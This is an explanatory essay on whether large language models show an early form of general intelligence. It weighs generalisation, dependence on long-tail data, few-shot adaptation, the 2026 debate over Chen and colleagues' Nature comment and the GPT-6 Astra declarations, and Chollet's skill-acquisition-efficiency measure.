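# Do large models show an early form of general intelligence? Generalisation, rare data and adaptation as evidence

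## What is claimed, and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an artificial system with competence across a wide range of cognitive tasks. For decades, all working systems were narrow, such as programs that could only play chess or only read number plates. In 2020 the company OpenAI presented GPT-3, which could translate, summarise, answer questions and do simple sums without being trained separately for any of these tasks. GPT-3 is a large model, meaning a neural network with billions of parameters (numbers adjusted during training) that a developer trains once on very broad data and then puts to many uses.

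Some researchers hold that large models show an early form of general intelligence. Their evidence is that the models generalise widely, depend less than older systems on rare or hand-labelled data, and adapt to new tasks with little extra data or training. Critics often accept that the models perform well but reject the conclusion. Some of the disagreement is about experiments, but much of it is about what "general", "rare" and "early" mean.

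### The claim as the Beijing Academy put it

An early full statement of the claim came in March 2022 from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), written by about a hundred researchers from nineteen institutions, surveys what Chinese researchers call "big models". The academy had a stake in the matter because it had released its own model, WuDao, with 1.75 trillion parameters, in June 2021.

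Yuan and colleagues started from a practical complaint about deep learning as most firms practised it. Each application needed a new model, a large set of labelled examples to train it on, and specialists to tune it by hand. A model that worked in one setting usually failed in another. Big models offered a solution because a firm could use an existing one with little or no adjustment. Yuan and colleagues compared this arrangement to the electricity supply, with a few big producers of intelligence and many users who plug in.

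So far this is a claim about cost. In their section on the characteristics of big models, they went further and described such models as "showing the possession of this high-level intelligence realized by machines", meaning general human intelligence. They then listed three "features of general intelligence", which are best considered separately because they do not carry equal weight.

One feature is called "big-data driven". Developers usually pre-train language models on more than 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the authors liken this to a person taking in a wide range of knowledge early in life and forming a worldview from it. This is weak evidence of intelligence. It describes what goes into the model, and anyone who thinks intelligence consists in learning a lot from a little would count it against the model.

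"Multi-tasks adaptive" is a better candidate. One model can both write text and answer questions about it, much as a school-leaver with a general education can go on to any of several degrees. But Yuan and colleagues observe this feature only within a single domain. They write that dialogue and protein structure prediction each need pre-training on a large dataset from their own domain. This is breadth within language, or within proteins, which is some way short of what "general" suggests.

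"Few-shot" and "zero-shot" describe the ability to take on a task after seeing a handful of examples of it or none, respectively. The argument is that humans are good at this, so a machine that can do it has a degree of intelligence. The main evidence is GPT-3, which on some tasks did as well as models that had received extra training for them.

The claim weakens within a page, from "possession" in the introductory sentence to the statement, under multi-task adaptation, that big models "have the potential of general intelligence". Much of the later writing switches between possession and potential in the same way, although they are different claims.

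They say that with a big model, downstream tasks (the particular jobs people give it) need far less high-quality data than before. The second of the three properties comes from this claim, which is narrower than people sometimes assume.

The claim recurs in papers from 2023 to 2026. In *AI-Generated Content (AIGC)*, Wu, Gan and colleagues (2023) credited large models with better generalisation, cheaper training and better results on small datasets. In *Large language models*, Cao, Zhang and Zeng (2025) wrote of their "general intelligence characteristics". The survey *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) calls them "one of the most representative foundations of general artificial intelligence".

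### How a model gets from training to a task

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. A language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Older methods needed a person to label each example, for instance by marking a photograph as showing a cat. To predict well across encyclopaedias, forums and computer code, the model has to pick up grammar, many facts and some ways of working through a problem.

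A downstream task is a specific job that someone uses or adapts a trained model to do, such as sorting a hospital's letters by urgency. There are two main ways to get the model to do it.

One is fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, also called weights, by training it further on a smaller dataset from the task itself. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) explains that pre-trained language models before GPT-3 could not handle an unseen task without fine-tuning, so developers needed a set of labelled examples and a separate copy of the model for each task.

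The other is in-context learning. The user writes an instruction into the prompt, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model continues from there. A test is called few-shot if the prompt includes a handful of examples and zero-shot if it contains only an instruction. The model's weights do not change, so whatever it picked up from the examples is lost when the session ends unless someone supplies them again. The camps disagree about whether "learning" is the right word for this.

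Yuan and colleagues use "few-shot" for both prompting and fine-tuning on a small dataset. The term therefore covers two mechanisms with different resource requirements, and a result about one does not automatically hold for the other.

The models people use today have been trained further after pre-training, which complicates the data claim. *A Survey of Large Language Models* calls this stage "post-training" and includes in it supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues describe the usual order as training on unlabelled text, then fine-tuning on instructions, then reinforcement learning from human judgements of the model's answers. The company that makes the model therefore pays for a great many human-written examples and ratings before any application developer uses it, so part of what the developer saves is a cost the company has already paid.

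### New cases and new kinds of case

"Generalisation" has a weak sense and a strong one, and the claim sounds very different depending on which a writer has in mind.

In the weak sense a model generalises if it performs well on cases that were not in its training data. Tao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Outline of Prognostics and Health Management Large Model*, a study of how large models could help engineers predict machine failures, define it this way, as accurate prediction on new data. Statistics has a precise version. Suppose the training examples are random draws from some distribution P. Let L_train be the model's average error on those examples, and L_P its expected error on fresh draws from P. Then

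generalisation gap = L_P − L_train

and a branch of theory known as "probably approximately correct" learning gives conditions under which the gap is, with high probability, small. The guarantee has a condition attached, which is that the fresh cases also come from P. If they come from a different distribution Q, a small gap on P promises nothing about the error on Q. Cases of that sort are out-of-distribution: they differ in kind from the training data and are not merely new cases of the same kind.

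Addition illustrates the difference. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. If a model trained on half of them scores well on the other half, it generalises in the weak sense. A model that has learned the rule for carrying will also be able to add twelve-digit numbers, but one that has learned a good approximation for three-digit sums may fail completely, and we could not have predicted this from its three-digit score.

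*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) defines generalisation in the strong sense, as success on tasks or in situations that "differ qualitatively" from the system's earlier experience or training. It also notes that outsiders typically don't know what was in a language model's training data or how the model works inside, so they can hardly tell a general ability from memory of similar examples, or from a shortcut that happens to work on the test. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Coverage is the extent to which the training data contain problems *like* those in the test. A test can be free of contamination even if the training data contain many similar problems.

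Cao and colleagues mix the two senses. They first say that in-context learning lets a model adapt to tasks whose inputs differ significantly from the training distribution, which is generalisation in the strong sense. A little later they attribute generalisation to analogy, interpolation and the reuse of learned patterns, which let models "excel in handling similar tasks", and this is the weak sense. Both claims could be true of different tasks, but the paper is a commentary and reports no experiment of its own. Only the first claim, if it held up, would support a claim to general intelligence.

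### The long tail, and two ways of depending on it

In most large collections of text, a few items occur very often and many occur rarely. The rare items form the long tail. Under Zipf's law, a standard idealisation, an item's count is inversely proportional to its rank, so if the most common item occurs C times, the item at rank r occurs C/r times. If a corpus follows this law and mentions 100,000 different people, the most famous of them a million times, the person mentioned least appears ten times.

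| Rank of the person | People in the band | Mentions per person | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 1,000,000 down to 100,000 | 24% |
| 11–100 | 90 | about 91,000 down to 10,000 | 19% |
| 101–1,000 | 900 | about 9,900 down to 1,000 | 19% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 9,000 | about 1,000 down to 100 | 19% |
| 10,001–100,000 | 90,000 | about 100 down to 10 | 19% |

A model that knew only the top thousand people would know 1% of all the people but would recognise 62% of the mentions. A system can therefore seem very well informed in ordinary use and still have enormous gaps. The bottom band holds nine-tenths of the people and nearly a fifth of all mentions, so the tail matters as a whole even though each person in it adds very little. More text would not remove the tail. Ten times as much would raise the person at rank 100,000 from 10 mentions to 100, but it would also bring in hundreds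 of thousands of new people further down.

"Low dependence on long-tail data" can mean two things here.

The claim can be about the developer of an application. For example, an engineer in the field that Tao and colleagues write about may want software to recognise a fault that a certain pump develops once in several years. Records of the fault are scarce, and labelled records are scarcer. If a large model can learn to spot it from thirty records where an older system would have needed three thousand (illustrative numbers), the engineer depends less on rare labelled cases.

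The claim can also be that the model copes well with things that were rare in its own pre-training data. For example, the same model might be asked for the maximum operating pressure of an obscure valve that four documents in its training text mention. The engineer's thirty records would not help it answer.

The statement about the developer can be true while the statement about the model is false. Labelled examples mainly show which of the model's existing abilities the user wants applied, where to draw the line between "fault" and "no fault", and what form the answer should take. They add little new knowledge. The model's information about the valve had to come from pre-training, where the valve is very rare. If a task needs both the format and the rare fact, a few examples will get the format right but leave the answer wrong.

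Yuan and colleagues claim that developers need less data for downstream tasks, so AI can enter fields where labels are hard to collect. How well the models themselves handle rare material is a separate question. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2025), though sympathetic to large models, concede in *Large AI Models and Their Applications* that models do poorly where the training data under-represent a group or a topic. Larger models do seem to handle rare material better. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reports that the advantage of larger language models over smaller ones was much greater on improbable sentences than on probable ones. Wei (2024), then a researcher at OpenAI, guessed in his talk *Intuitions on Language Models* that small models have to be selective about what they store, while large ones have room to memorise rare knowledge. If he is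 right, larger models store more of the rare material in their training data, but that material still has to be there.

### What "embryonic" could mean

Phrases such as "early form" and "embryonic form" do not all make the same claim, and their meaning depends on the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is disputed. Tao and colleagues define AGI as intelligence equal to or beyond that of humans, able to produce every intelligent behaviour of an average person. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, require success on diverse and complex tasks across domains "without the need for additional training", as well as the ability to learn and to keep what has been learned for later use. Proponents of the early-form claim offer fine-tuning that takes few resources as evidence of generality, whereas Mumuni and Mumuni's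 wording would count the need for any fine-tuning against it. These definitions share a requirement of competence across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but whether a system must also show that it can learn is disputed.

On one reading, "embryonic" means that large models already have part of general intelligence, so their breadth is real and their gaps are the parts still missing. The word "possession" in the Beijing text fits this reading, as does Cao and colleagues' "characteristics". Some researchers now drop the qualifier and say that current models have general intelligence. A critic of the claim, read this way, has to show that the models' apparent breadth is shallow or not the relevant kind.

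Another reading is that large models are a stage on the way to general intelligence. Wu and colleagues call them "a significant milestone in the development of AI towards general intelligence", and Bi and colleagues report that people regard them as a sign of AI's passage "from the weak to strong". This is a forecast, so today's test scores alone cannot settle it. The biological metaphor is also a little misleading, because an embryo itself develops into an adult, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, as a new network rather than growing it from GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion. A line of research might mature, and the question is whether more of the same method will produce general intelligence or whether some ingredient is missing. Mumuni and Mumuni think four are missing: embodiment, the grounding of symbols in the world, a grasp of causes, and memory.

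On the deflationary reading, large models only resemble general intelligence. Mumuni and Mumuni come close to this view of present systems, whose solutions in many cases "only exhibit external resemblance to human knowledge" because the models pick up observed patterns but miss the principles that produce them. They still expect progress once researchers add what is missing. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) goes further. It grants that such systems may emulate particular cognitive tasks well enough to beat people at them, but argues from biology that they will not surpass us in general intelligence.

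Someone can consistently believe that models have part of general intelligence and that they are a stage towards the rest. It is also consistent to see only a likeness today and expect the real thing from a successor. What nobody can hold together is the part and the mere likeness, and on that choice the three properties ought to provide evidence, provided that each is stated sharply enough to fail. Put as questions:

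1. How much of a model's ability survives when a problem differs in kind from its training data, as opposed to being a fresh example of a familiar kind?
2. How well does a model cope with facts and skills that were rare in its own pre-training data, whatever it saves the developer in labels?
3. How many examples, and how much further training, does a model need for a new task, and does the cost stay low when the task is one that its training did not cover?

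## The case that current models already have general intelligence

Some researchers think that today's large models already have general intelligence, without qualifiers like "early" or "embryonic". They accept most of what critics report about the models' mistakes, but reply that people also make mistakes and are still considered generally intelligent. The dispute is therefore largely about what counts as general intelligence, and whether behaviour alone can show that a system has it.

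### From "sparks" to "already here"

The claim first appeared, cautiously, in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft examined GPT-4. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts, they showed that the model could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and they took this as a form of general intelligence. The researcher François Chollet had already made a standard objection in 2019, arguing that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason.

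Later in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, who used to direct research there, made a stronger claim. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they wrote that the models of the day, including Google's Bard, had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. They admitted that these models invented citations and got simple sums wrong, but compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general-purpose. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) reports this claim and the claim that models show "sparks" of AGI as separate expert opinions. They differ because sparks might be signs of something still to come.

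Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the models were general in five respects: topics, tasks, kinds of input and output, languages, and "instructability". The last is the most important to their argument. A narrow system performs tasks that its engineers foresaw and prepared labelled data for, whether there are fifty of them or just one. A model capable of in-context learning can attempt any task a user can describe. In one of their examples, the prompt defines "equiantonyms" as pairs of words with opposite meanings and the same number of letters, and then asks for some.

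They also wrote that general intelligence is continuous and belongs on a scorecard with many dimensions, yet that a "meaningful discontinuity" separates it from narrow intelligence. These statements are compatible if the range of tasks a system can attempt jumps while its performance on each improves gradually. A system could then be general and still bad at nearly everything, which Agüera y Arcas seems to accept. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Musser quotes him as dating AGI to the moment "when we started to have language". He thinks predicting the next word of a text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters it gains open-ended abilities. Musser points out that people do not work this way, since some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that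 language models have no such clean separation.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied to the 2023 essay within about a week. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), they accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of lowering the standard for general intelligence. They argued that language models of the time did not perform competently at "pretty much any information task", because the models could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess.

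Such lists of failures go out of date, and by early 2026 defenders of the claim were citing gold-medal performance in olympiads. Marcus and Davis also object that many technologies turn out to have uses their makers never planned, and this objection does not depend on the date. Engineers built graphics chips for video games, and they now train neural networks, but nobody calls the chips intelligent.

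The ENIAC comparison is open to the same objection. ENIAC was general-purpose but not intelligent, because a programmer worked out the method for each job and the machine carried it out. Whether the objection applies to a model depends on where its methods come from. The comparison with graphics chips fails if the model can work out how to do an unfamiliar task from a description, but holds up rather better if thousands of people had already written the method down in its training text. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were confident that the models could work out such methods, but they argued for this in their essay without reporting a test of it.

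### The argument in *Nature*

Four academics at the University of California San Diego made this case most fully in February 2026, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article that *Nature* invited. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy, answered yes and called the evidence clear (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026).

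They start from a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and then refine it. The philosopher Feser (2026) quotes the refinement in full in a hostile essay, *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. Under the refined definition, general intelligence requires enough breadth, meaning abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and enough depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. Clear cases determine how much is enough. For example, humans have general intelligence, but a pocket calculator does not, even though it beats every human at arithmetic.

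Next they remove conditions that they think do not belong. According to Erika Johnson, who wrote up the argument for the university, a system need not be perfect, master every field, work the way a human brain does, or surpass humans. Chen told her that the debate "often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence". No person could pass a test that demanded expertise in everything, so such a test cannot be the standard for a machine.

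The step that does most of the work concerns evidence. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on a philosophy news site, quotes them, Chen and colleagues observe that we do not "peer inside their heads" when we judge other people. We go by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. No single test is decisive, but the evidence mounts up, and they say the same should go for machines. They sort the evidence into tiers:

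| Tier | What it demands | Their verdict on the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Basic literacy, adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and not required, since few humans manage it |

The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, asks whether a judge who exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine can tell which is which. Johnson reports that in March 2025 other researchers at the same university found that judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Hence Chen's conclusion: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." (LLMs are large language models.)

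The argument works only if a given performance is equally good evidence whether a person or a model produces it. When a person passes a law exam, we infer that they can also handle many related questions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, earlier allies of the argument, conceded in 2023 that this inference is much weaker for a model, because developers often tune it to the exact types of question in the exam. They added that the models were not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors, whatever their marks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, agrees that current models pass the Turing test, but describes much of their human-like behaviour as brittle, with small changes to a question leading them astray. A gold medal is impressive in either case, but it is stronger evidence of other abilities when a person wins it.

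Leiter (2026) asked the readers of his philosophy blog *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* and received 51 replies. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that this had been true for more than two years. Another reader complained that comparing a model with a single person is too generous to the model, which has vastly more memory, data and energy. He likened it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that flight had been achieved. Whether efficiency is part of intelligence is close to the centre of the disagreement. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues do not include it, so this objection would not affect their conclusion.

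### New problems, slow learning and the lack of a body

Chen and colleagues replied in advance to a series of objections, and the replies are of uneven quality.

One objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding and so must fail on truly new problems. Models' olympiad results, part of the expert tier, count against the claim that they must fail, because organisers set new problems each year. If a critic then asks for revolutionary discoveries, Chen and colleagues reply that this is more than we ask of individual people. That reply is fair, but it doesn't cover the many kinds of new problem between an unseen contest problem and a scientific revolution.

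Several of Leiter's readers argued about that middle ground. One maintained that language models only interpolate between examples they have seen and never extrapolate beyond them, though he granted that most human work, including science, is interpolation too. Another answered that the distinction barely applies. Each input to a model is a point in a space with so many dimensions that almost any new point lies outside the region that the training examples enclose. By that test, models extrapolate constantly. This rebuts the claim that models never extrapolate, but it leaves open how far a new problem can differ from familiar ones before performance collapses. When a reader asked whether models solve novel mathematics problems with new or known techniques, another pointed to recent AI-assisted solutions of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and judged that they fell in between,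 closer to known techniques.

Another objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas language models need enormous quantities of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who got there in a year. This is true, and it answers the objection if intelligence is the competence someone ends up with. But if both masters took up Go for the first time, most people would bet on the one who learned chess in a year, and would call that player more intelligent, or at least more gifted. The comparison works only by considering a single skill at a fixed level, which Chollet's view of intelligence rules out. The philosopher Elisa Freschi, commenting at Daily Nous, went further and took the gap in data as a sign that infants recognise patterns where models rely on volume. That is one explanation of the gap,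 but the gap alone does not establish it.

They concede that in February 2026 even coding agents typically acted only when a user set them a task, but they argue that intelligence does not require autonomy. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when somebody asks. Will Conner, another commenter there, objected that it is at least plausible that a *generally* intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Anyone who thinks so will deny that the Oracle is generally intelligent, so the example will persuade only people who already think general intelligence does not require autonomy.

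*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) criticises claims that AGI already exists for treating wide competence as a sign of agency or human-like understanding. The criticism about agency does not apply to Chen and colleagues, who explicitly separate intelligence from agency. *Six misconceptions* also rejects flat denial, crediting models with "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains", but says they lack a body, a stable internal state and the ability to keep learning while in use.

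One reply to the objection that models lack a body is that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Hawking is a good counterexample to the view that a thinker must be able to move. But he doesn't count against Conner's view that general intelligence requires taking in feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it, because he did that all his life.

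In the same discussion, Daniel Story raises a more awkward problem. Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do. Yet they accuse critics of anthropocentric bias for insisting on tasks that involve moving about in the physical world. Story concludes that a disembodied alien might well be intelligent without having AGI as Chen and colleagues define it.

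They could reply that motor skills are not "cognitive", but Feser complains that they never define the word. If it means "requiring intelligence", he says, the definition is circular. A better response would be to drop the human task list and judge only breadth and depth, with humans as a clear case of general intelligence and calculators as a clear case of its absence. That version is consistent, but it makes the conclusion less dramatic, because reasonable people will differ on how much breadth is enough. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the article, similarly describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so models may have it in one sense and not in another.

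### Whether behaviour is enough

Unlike the earlier objections, the philosopher Tim Maudlin's argument at Daily Nous challenges the method itself. It starts from an old thought experiment about a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that looked up the right row would pass any typed test, but no one would call it intelligent. So, Maudlin argues, intelligence cannot consist in behaviour.

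The table would also pass some of the subtler tests. Critics say that language models lack a model of the world, and Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. The table could include answers to those questions.

The table could never exist, because a keyboard with 100 characters allows 100^1,000, or 10^2,000, possible messages of a thousand characters, and the observable universe holds only roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin knows this and considers it irrelevant because the point is conceptual. He is right that good behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, but Chen and colleagues do not need a guarantee. Feser and Maudlin both read their argument as an inference to the best explanation of the observed behaviour, and a complete table of answers cannot be the explanation for any real machine. GPT-3 has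 only about 10^11 parameters, so whatever produces its replies must be far more compact than a list of them. Compactness does not prove intelligence, but it removes the rival explanation that gave the thought experiment its force. Maudlin also says that language models prove an unintelligent system can behave well without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

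His other argument is stronger. An inference to the best explanation should use all the evidence, including how a thing came to be. A glance is enough to tell you that a grocer's apple grew on a tree, but it would not be enough if you knew that many people had been working hard to make things that look like fruit. It is not prejudice to treat a person and a language model differently, because we know that the person grew up and went to school, and that engineers built the model and trained it on human writing.

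The objection that models only imitate human text is stronger against some of the evidence than the rest. Training on billions of human sentences would produce fluent, human-sounding conversation even without intelligence, so the 73% result in the Turing test is weak evidence. A correct solution to a previously unsolved problem is harder to explain as imitation, because there was no existing solution to imitate.

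In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as two black boxes and compare their outputs. He argues that only the mind is a black box. We do not know how it produces behaviour, so intelligence is the only explanation we have. We do know that a language model works by statistical optimisation of token prediction, and he argues that this is enough to explain what it does without appealing to understanding. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

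People and models do differ in one respect, because we formed the concept of intelligence by looking at people. But "it predicts tokens" explains a model's behaviour only in outline. It does not explain why a model solves one olympiad problem and fails the next, and Bergen told Johnson that researchers "lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged". Vannacci's test also looks impossible for any computer to pass, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, yet he says that AGI is possible in principle. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour in full, the same test would seem to imply that people were no longer intelligent.

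Feser takes the hardest line, holding that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. In his view, computers only simulate this, since they process symbols by their physical form without grasping their meaning. He compares them to a stage magician, whose tricks may become more convincing but will not turn into magic, because the methods are of the wrong kind. He therefore refuses to treat the question as a choice between competing explanations.

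Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call this type of criticism "prescriptive" because it requires a system to be built in a certain way, whatever tests it passes. They reject it on the grounds that a good enough test should suffice. Neither their rejection nor Feser's insistence is an argument. Feser's position does not change what anyone should expect to observe, since a person could accept everything he says and still believe that a model will outperform every human scientist. Readers of his essay asked whether there is some task that computers will never perform because it requires intelligence, and the essay names none.

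### The declarations of September 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, the people saying that AGI had arrived were mostly academics. On 3 September, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model to a limited group of business customers, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later look back on Astra as the moment AGI was created. He said that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*) and that he left it to readers to decide (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", according to the headline of Revell (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

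Both men have a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained it. Huang had also said that AGI was achieved back in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, so Astra cannot be what convinced him. OpenAI's launch materials do not make the claim.

They were also making a different claim from Chen and colleagues. OpenAI's charter reserves the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most "economically valuable work". This is a harder standard, since Chen and colleagues consider both autonomy and superiority to humans irrelevant. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model can operate a computer, and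 took about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, where the model has to automate a workflow of several steps. These are good results, and the time saved is considerable, but they fall well short of showing that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

Brockman also pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, called the result meaningful progress but added "we are not claiming that it is AGI". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said that the puzzles measure one part of intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. A few such failures would be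 compatible with the definition used by Chen and colleagues, who do not require perfection, but a long list would not, because the definition covers almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions of AGI. "Economically valuable" depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, and "generally smarter than humans", another OpenAI definition, does not specify which humans, which tasks or which tools. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But that is a reason to withhold judgement, and it counts equally against people who are certain that Astra falls short. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" term.

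Two veterans of the field gave Musser different reasons. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. By Chen and colleagues' standard, a system that could do whatever Goertzel can do would pass easily. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, said that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. He said it would be more compact than we are, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. Bach is judging systems by how they get their abilities. By that standard, the main evidence against calling the models intelligent is their vast training data, which Chen and colleagues set aside with the example of the chess master.

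## The case that wide competence is not general intelligence

Bach's complaint that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet belongs to an older line of argument, which Chollet (2019) put into mathematical form in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that no number of skill tests can measure intelligence, because intelligence is the ability to acquire skills. If he is right, the breadth that Chen and colleagues point to is weak evidence of general intelligence.

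### How developers can buy skill

People have to learn chess, and the abilities they use to learn it would help them learn many other things, so it is reasonable to think strong players are intelligent. The same reasoning fails for a chess program. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, but researchers then found that neither the program nor what they had learned by building it could be applied to anything except similar board games.

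Chollet thinks developers can raise a system's skill in two ways without improving its ability to generalise. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did, or they can supply more practice data. To show how far data alone can go, he describes a simple program that stores each situation it has met in a video game together with a good move. In a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar stored one. With a dense enough store, this program could play any video game well, because developers can generate as much play as they like.

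He thought the deep learning of 2019 worked much like this. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play when it beat top human players. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and within days non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet's program is a better rival explanation of good behaviour than Maudlin's table of replies to every possible conversation, which nobody could build. Chollet's program is simple enough for a student to write, and it needs only enough stored cases for one of them to be close to any new case.

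Chollet argues that AI's successes at particular tasks did require intelligence, but that it was the researchers' intelligence, and the programs are only the product of their thinking. This is his answer to defenders of AI, who have long complained that critics decide after each success that the task never needed intelligence. He concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is the task of learning many new things.

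That answer applies better to Deep Blue than to a large model. IBM's engineers knew their machine would play chess, whereas the developers of a large model cannot list everything users will ask it to do. Chollet allows for this, since he would give a system credit for handling situations that neither it nor its developers had encountered. But millions of people wrote the text a large model trains on, so their knowledge went into the model too.

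### The formula, with an example

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ V × S × G / (P + E) ]

He measures knowledge by the length of computer programs. The solution to a task here means the shortest program that performs it well enough, and P, E and G are each an amount of information divided by the solution's length.

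- **V** is the value that the person doing the measuring places on the task. Tasks that matter to nobody get zero, so V settles which tasks count.
- **S** is the level of skill the system has to reach. A fair comparison sets the same level for every system.
- **P**, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system already holds before it practises.
- **E**, for experience, is the relevant new information that practice offers. It can exceed 1, because information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again when it comes round again.
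- **G**, generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that would still be missing if you combined what the system held at the start with the simplest program that gets every practice case right. If that simplest program already passes the test, G is zero.

The full version also weights each possible course of practice by its probability, so a system that reaches level S only some of the time scores lower.

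Suppose that the solution to a task is 1,000 bits (binary digits) long, that V is 1, and that three systems all eventually get 90% of the test cases right, so S is 0.9. Systems A and B both start with 100 of these bits, and G is 0.5 for both. Each practice example carries 90 bits of relevant information. A absorbs everything and has the whole solution after 10 examples, so its E is 900/1,000, or 0.9. B absorbs so little from each example that it needs 10,000. Nearly all of these still contain about 90 bits that are new to B, so its E is roughly 900.

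| System | Practice examples | P | E | G | Test score | Intelligence at this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.45 |
| B | 10,000 | 0.1 | about 900 | 0.5 | 90% | about 0.0005 |
| C | 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | at most 0.01 | 90% | at most 0.009 |

A and B have the same test score, but by the formula A is about 900 times more intelligent at this task. The example probably understates the gap, because the simplest program that fits 10,000 examples is likely to resemble the solution more closely than the simplest one that fits 10. That would make B's G smaller and lower its intelligence score further.

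System C also needs only 10 examples, but only because its developers built in 990 of the 1,000 bits beforehand. Its P and E add up to 1, as A's do, but only 10 bits were missing at the start, so G cannot exceed 0.01 and C scores at most a fiftieth of what A does.

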